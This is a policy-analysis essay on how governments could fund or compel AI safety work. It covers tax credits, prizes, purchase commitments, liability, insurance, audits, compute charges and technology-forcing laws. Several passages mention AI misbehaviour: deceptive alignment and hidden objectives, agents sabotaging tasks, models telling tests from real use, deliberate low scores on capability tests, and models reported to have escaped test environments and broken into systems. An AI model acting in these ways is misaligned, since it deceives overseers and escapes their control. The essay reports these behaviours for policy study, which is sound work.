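Arbel proposes a tax credit for businesses that use AI systems with a safety certificate. A business might get back 10% of what it pays for such a system, whichever country the developer comes from. Arbel compares this to US tax breaks for energy-efficient products, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign theirs. However, AI safety is harder to certify than energy efficiency. A laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use, but no reliable test exists for one of the properties Arbel wants to certify: resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals.

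The credit would also make AI cheaper to use. If all the main providers earned the certificate, none would have an advantage over the others, but the government would still pay 10% of their customers' bills, which would increase demand for their products.

Arbel addresses spillovers through patents. A company that invented a safety method would have to license it to everyone at a modest royalty, so rivals could use the method and the inventor would still earn something. The government would not need to choose a project or guess a method's value beforehand, because royalties would depend on how many companies used it. But much safety research produces general ideas and software techniques that are hard to patent, and a developer can't easily tell whether a rival uses one inside a private model.

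Arbel also suggests a presidential medal for about three organisations a year. The precedent is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which comes with no money. An analysis for the US standards agency that runs the award estimated its benefits at roughly 820 times its costs. Arbel also cites a government programme that recognises safe workplaces and whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. These figures probably overstate the benefits of both schemes, since well-run companies are more likely to apply. A medal is still cheap enough to try, and AI companies compete hard for researchers, who may care whether an employer has won one.

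Arbel considers relabelling the most serious objection to research subsidies. He replies that companies already have every reason to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. He may be right about diverting money, but a company can relabel without diverting any, by continuing the same research and describing it differently on a tax form.

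### Prizes and the AI Cyber Challenge

To award a prize, the government has to define success and test for it, but it doesn't have to decide what counts as safety research. For example, in August 2023 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Such systems can protect society against criminals who use AI for hacking, though they don't make AI models themselves safer.

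The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, so they knew what the systems should find. Teams earned points for each flaw they found and more for a patch that removed it without breaking the program. In the 2024 semi-final, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws. In the final a year later, seven systems together found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

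Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Two security companies, Trail of Bits and Theori, won $3 million and $1.5 million. The frontier developers weren't among the finalists, though several supplied models for the teams. DARPA had the finalists publish their systems as open source.

Only $8.5 million of the $29.5 million in prize money depended on the final. The seven finalists had each received $2 million for reaching it, and seven small businesses had each received $1 million at the start to help them compete. These early payments made the challenge partly push funding. With a pure prize, competitors bear all the financial risk, which small teams may not be able to afford.

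The risk also limits how much research a prize can attract. If five equally good teams compete for $10 million, and one of them is sure to win, each can expect to win $2 million on average and won't want to spend more. If only one company has the necessary skills and it gives itself a one-in-four chance, it will spend at most $2.5 million. When success is unlikely, a government therefore has to offer much more than the research costs, and it may not know the cost or the odds.

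A company can't win this kind of prize by relabelling other work as safety research, because its system has to find the hidden flaw. It can still win with a system it had already built, and then the government gets a useful system but no additional research. The government can also end up paying directly for capability, since a program that finds flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too. Here the government relied on the patching and on open publication to favour defence.

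Planting flaws could work for alignment as well. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth team failed and, unlike the others, had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data. A government could turn this into a regular competition with new models each time. It would still have to check whether a method that detects planted goals also detects those that arise by accident.

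### Buying a safeguard before it exists

A prize-winning method may never become something companies use. To address this, funders can make an advance purchase commitment, a promise to buy the finished product in quantity. The best-known example is for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Poor countries couldn't pay enough to persuade manufacturers to build factories for these vaccines, so in 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying them.

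Manufacturers agreed to supply vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The donors paid another $3.50 a dose for about the first fifth of the doses. Each manufacturer's share of the donors' $1.5 billion depended on how much it promised to supply. If no vaccine had met the requirements, the donors would have owed nothing.

Pneumococcus has many strains. To qualify, a vaccine had to cover those behind at least 60% of serious infections in the region where doctors would use it, including three named strains. Independent experts could check this before the donors paid. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that manufacturers supplied enough vaccine for more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives.

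This success is better evidence that the method can expand manufacturing than that it can encourage research. The first two suppliers, GSK and Pfizer, already had suitable vaccines in late trials when the donors made their plans, and critics, including Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that the donors paid them too much. Kremer and colleagues defend the commitment mainly as a way to get factories built. They also note that the pneumococcal vaccine spread through poor countries almost five years faster than a vaccine against rotavirus, which had no such commitment. Rewarding a safeguard that nobody has invented yet would be a harder test of the method.

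A government could promise to buy a specific safety tool, such as a monitor that watches AI agents and warns when one is sabotaging its task. The contract could require the monitor to catch 99% of sabotage attempts in secret tests and to work on models from several developers. A promise to buy "alignment" wouldn't be enough, because there is no agreed way to check whether a company has delivered it.

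It would also have to limit false alarms. If an agency's AI agents take a million actions a day, a monitor that wrongly flags one action in a thousand produces a thousand false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore it. A limit of one in a million would be more useful, but perhaps too strict for any company to accept.

The contract would then need yearly tests on new models, since a monitor that catches today's agents may miss next year's. If the government paid by the year and stopped when the monitor failed, the company would bear the risk of its monitor becoming obsolete. This is an advantage over grants and tax credits, which leave some or all of that risk with the government.

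The company would ask for a high price in return. If the research costs $200 million and has an even chance of success, the company must earn $400 million from the contract when the research succeeds, before subtracting the research cost, to break even on average. It also needs to trust that the government will still pay several years later, perhaps after an election. For the vaccine, the donors made legally binding promises, and the World Bank guaranteed the money.

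If the company had almost finished the monitor already, much of the $400 million would pay for work already done. The government should therefore commit early, but that is when it knows least about what to ask for. So advance purchases suit safeguards whose purpose people can describe precisely, even if nobody knows how to build them yet. Grants are better for research on what might go wrong with future systems.

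### Cheaper computing power

Governments can also give researchers computing power. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing alongside its grants, so university researchers can run experiments they couldn't otherwise afford.

If a government gives a frontier developer 1,000 chips for safety research, the developer can move 1,000 of its own chips from safety to capability research. The government's chips would all run safety experiments, as required, but the subsidy would still have increased capability research. To prevent this, the government would have to know how the company would have divided its own chips without the subsidy.

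Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. They find that subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that cares only somewhat more can often make the race more dangerous. To choose which company to subsidise, a government would have to know how much each one cares about safety, but every company that wanted the subsidy would claim to care a great deal.

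The United States' general research tax credit already covers certain payments for the use of someone else's computers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*. OpenAI wants the government to widen the rule, and the article supports a version that covers capacity a company reserves in another firm's data centre. That change would make both safety research and capability research cheaper. A special credit for safety research would encourage a company to shift its balance towards safety only to the extent that the credit exceeds what all research receives.

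### Why subsidies may not slow a race

In Tsoy's model of everyday errors, subsidies increase total safety. A race for market leadership is a harder case, because a subsidy for safety research doesn't change what a company gains by winning. Gan examines this gain in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where "prize" means commercial leadership, not government money.

If one of the three companies in the model finishes a month later than its rivals, it loses about 2.75% of the value it expects to have at the end of the race. About 0.25% comes from waiting longer for profits and 2.5% from a smaller chance of leading the market. Since the company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, it accepts another month only if the delay lowers the total danger by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. Total danger is the sum of the monthly risks. If all three companies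 kept to a common pace, delay wouldn't change anyone's chance of leading, so they would accept another month for a reduction of 0.25 points.

Gan then raises the share of computing power that goes to safety at all three companies and lets them choose how much to put into capability research:

| Safety share | Capability share the companies choose | Risk of catastrophe in a race | Risk with a common pace |
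|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

More safety research makes development less dangerous at any given speed, so another month of delay prevents less harm and the companies speed up. Gan's formulas imply that a safety share of 25% would have reduced the risk to about 46% if the companies had kept capability research at 50%. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 54%, and about a quarter of the benefit disappears. If safety research becomes more productive instead, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

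The model probably exaggerates this response. In the last row, the companies divide all their computing power between safety and capability and leave none for customers, because Gan doesn't count the revenue they earn from customers during the race. Real companies need that revenue, which limits how far they can speed up. Even in the model, most of the benefit of extra safety research remains.

Requiring companies to publish their safety findings, as ARI's rule does, wouldn't remove their reason to race. In Gan's model, the race slows to the common pace if every company immediately publishes its capability findings, because no company can then get ahead. Few companies would agree to that for a tax credit, and the findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model doesn't include.

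A government could pay companies directly to slow down, but paying only one would achieve little. If one of the three adopted the common pace, the other two would slow down only partly, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three adopted it. The payment would also have to be very large. At the common pace, a company that finished a month before its rivals would gain roughly 2.7% of its expected value, or about $27 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. This figure depends on an assumed strength of the contest, so it is not an estimate of a real price. But even if it is ten times too high, the payment for one month's delay would still be more than 75 times the $35 million in the tax example.

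## Which incentives make neglect of safety costly?

A government can also make companies pay when they neglect safety. It can hold them liable for damage, require them to insure against it, fine them for failing an audit, or charge them for computing power. These measures lead a company to do safety research only if the research reduces what it expects to pay.

### Liability and the limit of a company's assets

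Liability law lets people sue a company for compensation if it harms them. If a developer sees a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it $500 million in damages, its expected loss is $50 million. A research project that halves that chance is then worth up to $25 million to the developer. The developer chooses the project, so officials don't have to know beforehand which research will work.

However, a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company would lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. If a $2 billion research programme would halve the risk, it would prevent $5 billion in expected damage and save the company just $500 million. The public would gain from the programme, but the company would lose $1.5 billion by paying for it.

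Once the damage exceeds $100 billion, its size no longer matters to the company. It would gain nothing from research that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion. And if the disaster would destroy the company's business even without a lawsuit, liability adds no incentive, because the company would have nothing left to pay the victims.

Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. Trout notes that limited assets can also make precautions slightly cheaper, because if the company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on them would have gone to its victims anyway. With a 1% risk, though, that discount is only about one cent on the dollar.

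Trout asks whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, which is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but many start-ups couldn't, and OpenAI might have had to ask its investors for more money. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion in March 2025, and by September 2026 Reuters reported that it was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But a company can't pay victims with its valuation, much of which consists of expected profits that could vanish after a disaster.

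Trout's earlier work treated limited assets as the industry's main problem, but he has changed his mind. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks competition for the market affects them more. This is a guess about two people, and it concerns sums their companies might be able to pay. For a $1 trillion disaster, limited assets would still remove most of the incentive to prevent it.

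Companies can also reduce their liability without reducing the danger, for example by destroying evidence of their carelessness. Trout cites cybersecurity research that found insurers helped clients avoid liability by hiring lawyers who buried damaging information. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that a company was careless, so the company benefits less from hiding such evidence. Victims still have to show that the company's model caused the harm, which may be difficult if AI agents from several companies were involved.

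Liability is an even weaker incentive if harm takes years to appear. People breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed. A developer may also expect the government to rescue it, or at least pay for the emergency response, if the country depends on its AI.

### How an insurance premium pays for research

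Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for a possible disaster in advance. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing at least $20 billion in damage, an insurer that covers the first $20 billion has to charge about $200 million a year, plus its own costs. If research halves the risk and the insurer lowers the premium to match, the developer saves $100 million a year. Its managers can include that saving in next year's budget, whereas a lawsuit might never come.

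Insurance does little to make up for a company's limited assets. In the $1 trillion example, a $20 billion policy would raise the company's expected cost from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, still far below the expected harm of $10 billion. Trout puts the financial cushion of US property and casualty insurers, who cover such risks, at about $1.1 trillion, so they couldn't cover several $1 trillion disasters. He has suggested that the government could charge developers for the risk that no insurer will cover and spend some of the money on safety.

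Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout's question is when insurers reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. He looks first at whether companies take too little care without insurance, since otherwise insurers have nothing to correct. Then he looks at whether insurers have the means and the motive to make them more careful. These are the main conditions he identifies, with how far frontier AI meets them:

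| Insurers reduce risk most when | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Companies are too careless without insurance | Yes for catastrophes, much less for everyday errors |
| They have a few large customers | Yes |
| A single loss could badly hurt them | Only if the law requires large policies |
| Liability is clear and strict | Not settled |
| They understand what causes the losses | Only partly |
| Losses come from accidents, not crimes | Only for some dangers |
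| They specialise in the risk, or their customers own them | Someone would have to create such an insurer |

Frontier AI meets the condition about carelessness partly because companies are racing for the market and share a reputation that one company's accident could ruin. Trout adds that founders of technology start-ups tend to be overconfident, and that the company that builds a powerful system fastest is likely to be one that underestimates the danger. Even if every developer had good intentions, more developers would mean more chances that one misjudged the risk and released something disastrous.

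An insurer can afford to inspect a large customer closely, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. When a possible loss is small, insurers often sell cheap cover and learn the risk from claims. They can't do that if the first claim could bankrupt them. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance against frequent small leaks sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced accidents.

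Without a legal requirement, insurers mostly avoid catastrophic risks. For example, Trout expects nearly all existing policies to exclude failures of critical infrastructure and to limit the payout on each claim. Insurers already sell cover for everyday errors, such as invented facts, so he sees little reason to make that cover compulsory.

Trout's review of how insurers handle cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism suggests that they can usually price a known danger, even with little data, but do badly with dangers nobody has thought of. An insurer can model an AI agent that shuts down a power grid, but it can't charge a company for neglecting research on a kind of failure nobody has discovered.

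### After Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry offers evidence both for and against relying on insurers. American nuclear plants already had liability insurance at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and their insurer made real efforts to monitor them. The monitoring didn't prevent that accident, though nobody knows how many others it had prevented.

Afterwards, the plants' owners set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. A mutual belongs to its policyholders, so they benefit directly when it reduces losses. A plant has to join the institute to buy a policy, and the institute's inspections affect the plant's premium. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation, and thinks the government's power to revoke licences was essential to it. The institute once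 forced out a plant owner's top executives by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

The timing of payments may have mattered too. Since 1975, US law has required all nuclear operators to share the cost of a very large accident after it happens. But they created a mutual insurer and policed one another only after a real accident, when they also began to pay premiums in advance. The fright may have changed their behaviour more than the premiums did, so this history doesn't prove that compulsory insurance would work before an AI disaster.

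Trout wants a government to require developers to insure only against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised mutual. He would bar a developer from using an insurer that it owns and that covers no one else, because the developer would be paying premiums to itself. A mutual could also fund research whose benefits spill over to rivals, because its members would share both the cost and the savings from fewer claims.

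Car insurers have done something similar. They jointly funded a research institute and tested how well cars protect people in crashes long before the US road-safety agency did. But Trout doesn't expect an AI insurer to pay for entirely new ways of building AI, because these wouldn't reduce claims on the products it already covers. It would be more likely to fund tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to control AI agents that nobody fully trusts.

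A mutual insurer owned by a few large developers would also need outside supervision. Its members could agree to be lenient with one another, or set standards that newcomers can't afford to meet. Trout's employer, an AI insurer, didn't fund his research but could benefit if governments took his advice.

### Audits backed by fines

Fines are due before a disaster, while the company can still pay. Their effect depends on how well an auditor can tell a careful company from a careless one. If *F* is the fine, the gain from being careful is

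(*p*<sub>careless</sub> − *p*<sub>careful</sub>) × *F*,

where each *p* is the chance that such a company fails the audit.

In the earlier example, the company would lose $1.5 billion by paying for the $2 billion research programme. Suppose a careless company fails the audit two-thirds of the time and a careful one fails a tenth of the time. A fine of about $2.6 billion for failing would make the research worthwhile. If careless companies fail 30% of the time and careful ones 25%, the fine would have to be $30 billion. If both fail equally often, no fine is large enough, because doing the research wouldn't reduce a company's risk of being fined.

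The main problem with auditing AI safety is that nobody has an accepted test of whether a very capable model will stay under control. Trout traces the science of testing for dangerous capabilities back only to a paper from around the start of 2024. An auditor can still check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly. With access to OpenAI's records, for example, an auditor could have found out how much computing power the superalignment team received.

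If an auditor can check only documents, a company has reason to spend on documents. Trout describes this problem in insurance against employees' lawsuits, where insurers have mostly taught employers to avoid being sued rather than to treat people better. An AI developer could likewise write an excellent safety policy and leave its research budget unchanged.

Audits can lead to research even before anyone knows how to measure safety, if a law requires companies to pay for work on better tests and give the auditor the results. The auditor could verify the spending but would have trouble deciding what counts as safety research.

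### Charging for computing power

A charge on computing power avoids the problem of measuring safety, because the government only has to know how many chips a company uses and for how long. But the charge makes both safety research and capability research more expensive, so it can make AI more dangerous.

The race modelled in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* shows when this happens. A disaster at any developer harms them all, and the odds that a developer avoids one are

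*s* = *C* × *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>*a*</sup> / *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>*b*</sup>,

where *X*<sub>s</sub> is computing power for safety, *X*<sub>p</sub> is computing power for performance, and *C* is a constant. Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance of avoiding disaster.

The exponents are elasticities, meaning the percentage by which the odds change when computing power rises by 1%. If *a* is 0.5, 1% more computing power for safety improves the odds by about 0.5%. If *b* is 0.25, 1% more computing power for performance worsens them by about 0.25%. In the paper's notation, *b* is *θβ*, which combines how much computing power improves performance with how much better performance makes safety harder to achieve.

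For identical developers, a higher price of computing power raises safety only if performance spending harms safety more strongly than safety spending helps it (*b* > *a*). The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the paper's equations and graph support this version.

Suppose two developers each start with odds of 4 to 1, so the chance that neither causes a disaster is 64%. A charge then leads both to halve their computing power for safety and for performance:

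| Effect of safety spending (*a*) | Harm from performance spending (*b*) | Each developer's new odds | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.4 to 1 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 4.8 to 1 | 68% |

In the first case, developers lose more from doing less safety research than they gain from building weaker systems, while in the second the gain is larger. Real developers wouldn't cut both uses by exactly the same proportion, and in the model they choose the split. Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of assumptions and found that the condition held, though they didn't prove it mathematically.

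Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for frontier AI, so a government can't tell which row applies. Charging only for performance computing would avoid this problem, but it would encourage developers to relabel performance computing as safety computing. A general charge would also fund safety research only if the government spent the revenue on it.

In the model, charging one developer much less than the others for computing power can also raise safety. A small discount may reduce safety, because the favoured developer uses some of the cheap computing power to race harder. A large enough discount leaves the others with almost no chance of winning. The favoured developer then spends its cheap computing power on safety, because it no longer has to worry about the others and a disaster would still hurt it. As the price it pays approaches zero, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100%.

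This result assumes that winning is worth a fixed amount, however powerful the winner's AI turns out to be. If the developer also gains from having better AI sooner, it may keep rushing even without rivals. The government would also create a near-monopoly, and the model leaves out what customers would lose.

When better performance makes safety much harder, a discount that helps a weaker developer catch up can be dangerous, because it gives both developers more reason to neglect safety. In the model, helping the leader is safer, but when the trade-off between performance and safety is strongest, helping neither is safer still.

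### When nobody knows which technology is harmful

Companies can also respond to penalties by switching to a different kind of technology, and a government may not know which kind is safest. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares penalties and bans in this situation. (He is Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto, not the Li Gan who modelled computing power.)

In his model, scientists choose between two technologies, A and B, either of which may turn out to be harmful. People find out mainly by using them. Suppose A is worth $10 to a user after one advance and $20 after two, but it turns out to do $15 of harm to others. Using A then leaves society $5 worse off after one advance and $5 better off after two. Nobody yet knows whether B is harmful.

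Banning research on A is the worst policy in the model, because people go on using the early version. Banning use of the early version prevents the harm it causes, but scientists then have no reason to develop the improved version. A $15 tax stops people from using the early version and still gives scientists a reason to develop the improved one. Liability does the same, and it also makes users and developers of B consider what they would owe if B proved harmful. The government can't tax B in the model, because it has no evidence against B yet. Gans therefore finds liability at least as good as a tax, and a tax at least as good as a ban on use.

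Limited assets weaken liability here too. If B is worth $10 and does $15 of harm, its users and developers can pay only $10. If the chance of harm is 40%, they expect to pay $4 instead of $6, so people use B too much.

Gans's model also supports putting more scientists to work on a technology that may be harmful, which he calls doubling down. The extra scientists don't make the technology less harmful, but they can make it valuable enough to justify the harm. This argument for capability research holds only if the harm is less than the best version is worth. If A did $25 of harm, no version would be worth using and the case for a ban would be much stronger. Gans's ranking is therefore a poor guide to dangers on the scale of $1 trillion, especially if people could learn about the disaster only by suffering it. He also finds that when research can reveal harm before anyone uses a technology,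 that can be a reason to do the research first and wait.

History also doesn't clearly support waiting for harm before penalising neglect. In the early years of nuclear power, according to Gans, heavy-water reactors were cheaper to run than light-water ones and probably safer. But light-water reactors were chosen for submarines, companies kept improving that design, and heavy-water reactors fell behind. A penalty imposed after an accident would have had to outweigh decades of investment in light-water reactors.

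### Do penalties drive useful work away?

The main objection to all these measures is that they slow useful work or drive it abroad. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* (Stewart, 2010) describes the classical economic argument that rules impose costs on companies, which then have less to spend on innovation. Penalties can also be too heavy. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* cites a model in which both taxes and subsidies can reduce the risks of a race, but only taxes can suppress innovation too much.

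Some of the best evidence comes from French labour law, which applies many extra rules once a company has 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the share of companies that innovate falls sharply just below that size. When demand for their products rises, companies just under the limit also respond with much less innovation than others. A company with 49 employees has a reason to avoid any invention that would make it grow. The comparison is convincing because a company with 45 employees is otherwise much like one with 40.

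The French study, though, examines a rule whose cost companies can avoid by staying small, which a frontier developer can't do without giving up the race. A smaller AI company might stay small for the same reason if a costly duty began at a fixed size, so a government could make the cost rise gradually with size. The study also counts innovation of every kind, so it can't show whether a penalty for unsafe products would shift research towards safety.

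Regulation has shifted research in the chemical industry. Chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators damaged the ozone layer, and lead in petrol poisoned people. Gans points out that regulation made companies adopt alternatives and stimulated the research that made those alternatives practical. In both cases, however, people already knew what the harm was and could measure whether a substitute avoided it. AI developers would often have to find a substitute and also work out how to test whether it avoids the harm.

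*Regulation and Innovation*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, concludes that sweeping claims about whether regulation helps or hurts innovation are futile, because the effect depends heavily on how the rules are designed. The evidence on liability supports this. According to Trout, studies find that raising liability can increase innovation at some levels and reduce it at others.

The design of an incentive also affects how easily companies can avoid it by operating abroad. They can avoid a charge on computing power by using data centres in another country, which may welcome them. A rule that requires insurance or an audit before a company may sell its AI is harder to avoid, because it can apply wherever the developer trained the model. A company can escape such a rule only by giving up the country's customers, so a large market such as the United States can demand more than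 a small one. But even US rules of this kind wouldn't cover a company that develops a dangerous system abroad and never offers it for sale in the United States.

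## How can a rule be written for a capability that does not exist yet?

A law can penalise companies for lacking a safeguard that nobody has invented yet. Suppose Congress decides that from 2030 no company may sell an AI agent that runs a firm's computers unless a monitor reliably catches the agent's attempts at sabotage. A developer expects to earn $10 billion from such an agent, and believes a research programme would raise its chance of having a working monitor in time from 20% to 70%. If the developer is certain that the government will enforce the law, the programme is worth $5 billion to it today. If it thinks the chance of enforcement is only one in ten, the programme is worth $500 million.

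Whether the government enforces the law will depend on how many developers meet the deadline. If they all miss it, officials have to postpone it or ban a product that customers want, and they will probably postpone it. If one developer meets it, the others can't claim that the law demands the impossible, and the successful developer has the market to itself for a while. Each developer would therefore like to be the only one to comply, but the group is most likely to avoid enforcement if nobody tries very hard.

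### The Clean Air Act of 1970

Economists call such laws technology-forcing, and the best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. It required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. No carmaker knew how to do this in a mass-produced car. Carmakers could be fined up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules, more than most cars cost.

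The car industry had done little about exhaust pollution before then. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

The deadlines slipped repeatedly. The Environmental Protection Agency refused the carmakers' first request for more time in 1972, but a court made it reconsider, and in 1973 it gave them another year. More delays followed in 1974, 1975 and 1977. The hydrocarbon limit applied to 1980 models, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 models, six years late. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide target to a cut of about 75%, and the original limit came into force only in the 1990s.

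Even so, the law changed cars quickly. When the agency granted the extra year, it set interim limits that most carmakers could meet only with a catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Most new American cars had one from 1975. The basic idea dated from the 1950s, but lead in petrol ruined the catalyst, so the government also required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. Engineers then developed a converter that reduced all three pollutants at once. Honda had met the original 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter, which made it harder for American companies to argue that the limits were impossible to meet.

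Catalytic converters that arrived late still worked because cars changed little between 1975 and 1980, but an AI safeguard that arrived five years late would have to work on a very different system from the one its designers had in mind.

### What a car has that an AI model lacks

To enforce the limits, regulators ran a car on rollers through a fixed driving pattern, collected the exhaust and measured the pollutants in grams per mile. Anyone could repeat the test, and everyone agreed that fewer grams were better. AI safety has no equivalent unit. If a law required developers to make their models 90% less dangerous, neither engineers nor judges could tell whether a model met the requirement.

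Car emissions were also easier to regulate because smog was already making people ill and nobody had to forecast the harm. Suppliers such as Corning, which made the ceramic core of the catalytic converter, expected to profit from the law, so progress didn't depend only on carmakers, who disliked it. Some firms would like to sell AI safety tools, but they often need access to frontier models to develop them.

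Even a good measure can mislead if a product can detect when it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only during it. On the road, some produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. AI models are getting better at telling tests from real use without anyone programming them to, so a regulator would need to check how they behave in real use, by monitoring them after release as well as testing them before it.

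A technology-forcing rule for AI could start with a narrow goal that inspectors can measure, such as preventing any agent under test from reaching a computer outside its test environment. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all done this during tests, reaching the internet and breaking into other organisations' systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A company can check its progress towards this goal every day, but it would still have to worry about models that do harm without escaping.

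### What should switch a duty on

The Clean Air Act set dates for its duties to take effect. Nobody knows when an AI model will be able to run a large cyberattack on its own, so a set date may come too early or too late. A law can instead use a trigger, a condition that puts the duty into effect whenever someone meets it.

The computing power used in training is the easiest trigger to apply. A developer can estimate it before training begins, which gives some warning, and an inspector can check it without understanding the model. But computing power is only loosely related to danger. A large model trained on harmless data may be safer than a small one trained to find software flaws.

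A capability test comes closer to measuring what the government cares about, but the developer can run it only once there is a model to test. The developer also has a reason to want a low score, and can get one by using poor tools, giving the model too little time, or training it to do badly on that test. Even honest testers can disagree. By METR's calculations, a model with a measured time horizon of 20 hours could have a true time horizon anywhere from eight to 20 hours. If a law set the trigger at 16 hours, the company could reasonably argue that this model fell below it, and the regulator could reasonably argue that it didn't.

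An incident is stronger evidence than a test score, but someone may already have been harmed. Legislators can partly address this by counting near misses as incidents. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an "adverse AI incident" to cover loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and scheming by a model, and it includes attempts, according to Congress Docket's summary. Another bill, S. 4656, uses the looser phrase "materially concerning model behavior" in the text published by GovInfo. Looser wording can cover dangers that nobody has listed, but it also gives a company more room to decide that nothing concerning has happened.

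A precisely worded rule can still take effect too late. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, defines large-scale misuse of AI as misuse that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or a shift of more than 3% in an election. CFG wrote this definition to sort scenarios, not to start legal duties. As a legal trigger it would be clear but far too late, because the duties would start only after the harm had occurred.

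Incident triggers also discourage reporting. If a near miss brings new duties for the company that reports it, staff will learn not to look closely for problems. American aviation partly addresses this with a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that gives pilots limited protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. An AI law could offer similar protection and apply any new duty to all frontier developers at once, so the company that reported the problem wouldn't be worse off than its rivals.

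A government can combine the three, using computing power to decide which models to test, test results to decide which safeguards they need, and incidents to bring in models that the tests missed. The computing threshold can then be fairly low, because a harmless model that crosses it only has to be tested. Including a harmless model by mistake would be much more serious if crossing the threshold meant a ban.

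### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious American attempt to write such a rule is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It uses both computing power and capability as triggers. The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The head of the department would adjust the threshold every year, according to The Standard.

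The bill also permanently bans superintelligence, which it defines by what a system can do. That definition changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first summary Sanders and Casar published, applied the ban to AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that, when they introduced the bill, a system had to exceed people across most domains. The first wording would have banned an AI that was as good as people at most office work, but that part of the second would not. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, and nobody could safely test for that capability by letting a system attempt it.

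To stop development before it gets that far, the bill bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research.

Existing models may already have some of these traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, notes that the sponsors' press release said today's models can automate research and hack into computers. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both may be right, because a simple customer-service bot probably has none of the six traits, while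 the leading models could have several.

A trigger like "greatly accelerate" is hard to apply. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could disagree about whether that counts as "greatly". CFG's scenarios instead require AI to speed up the whole research process at least threefold. That threshold is clearer, but someone would still have to measure the speedup, and METR's figure describes how fast test scores improved, not how fast researchers worked.

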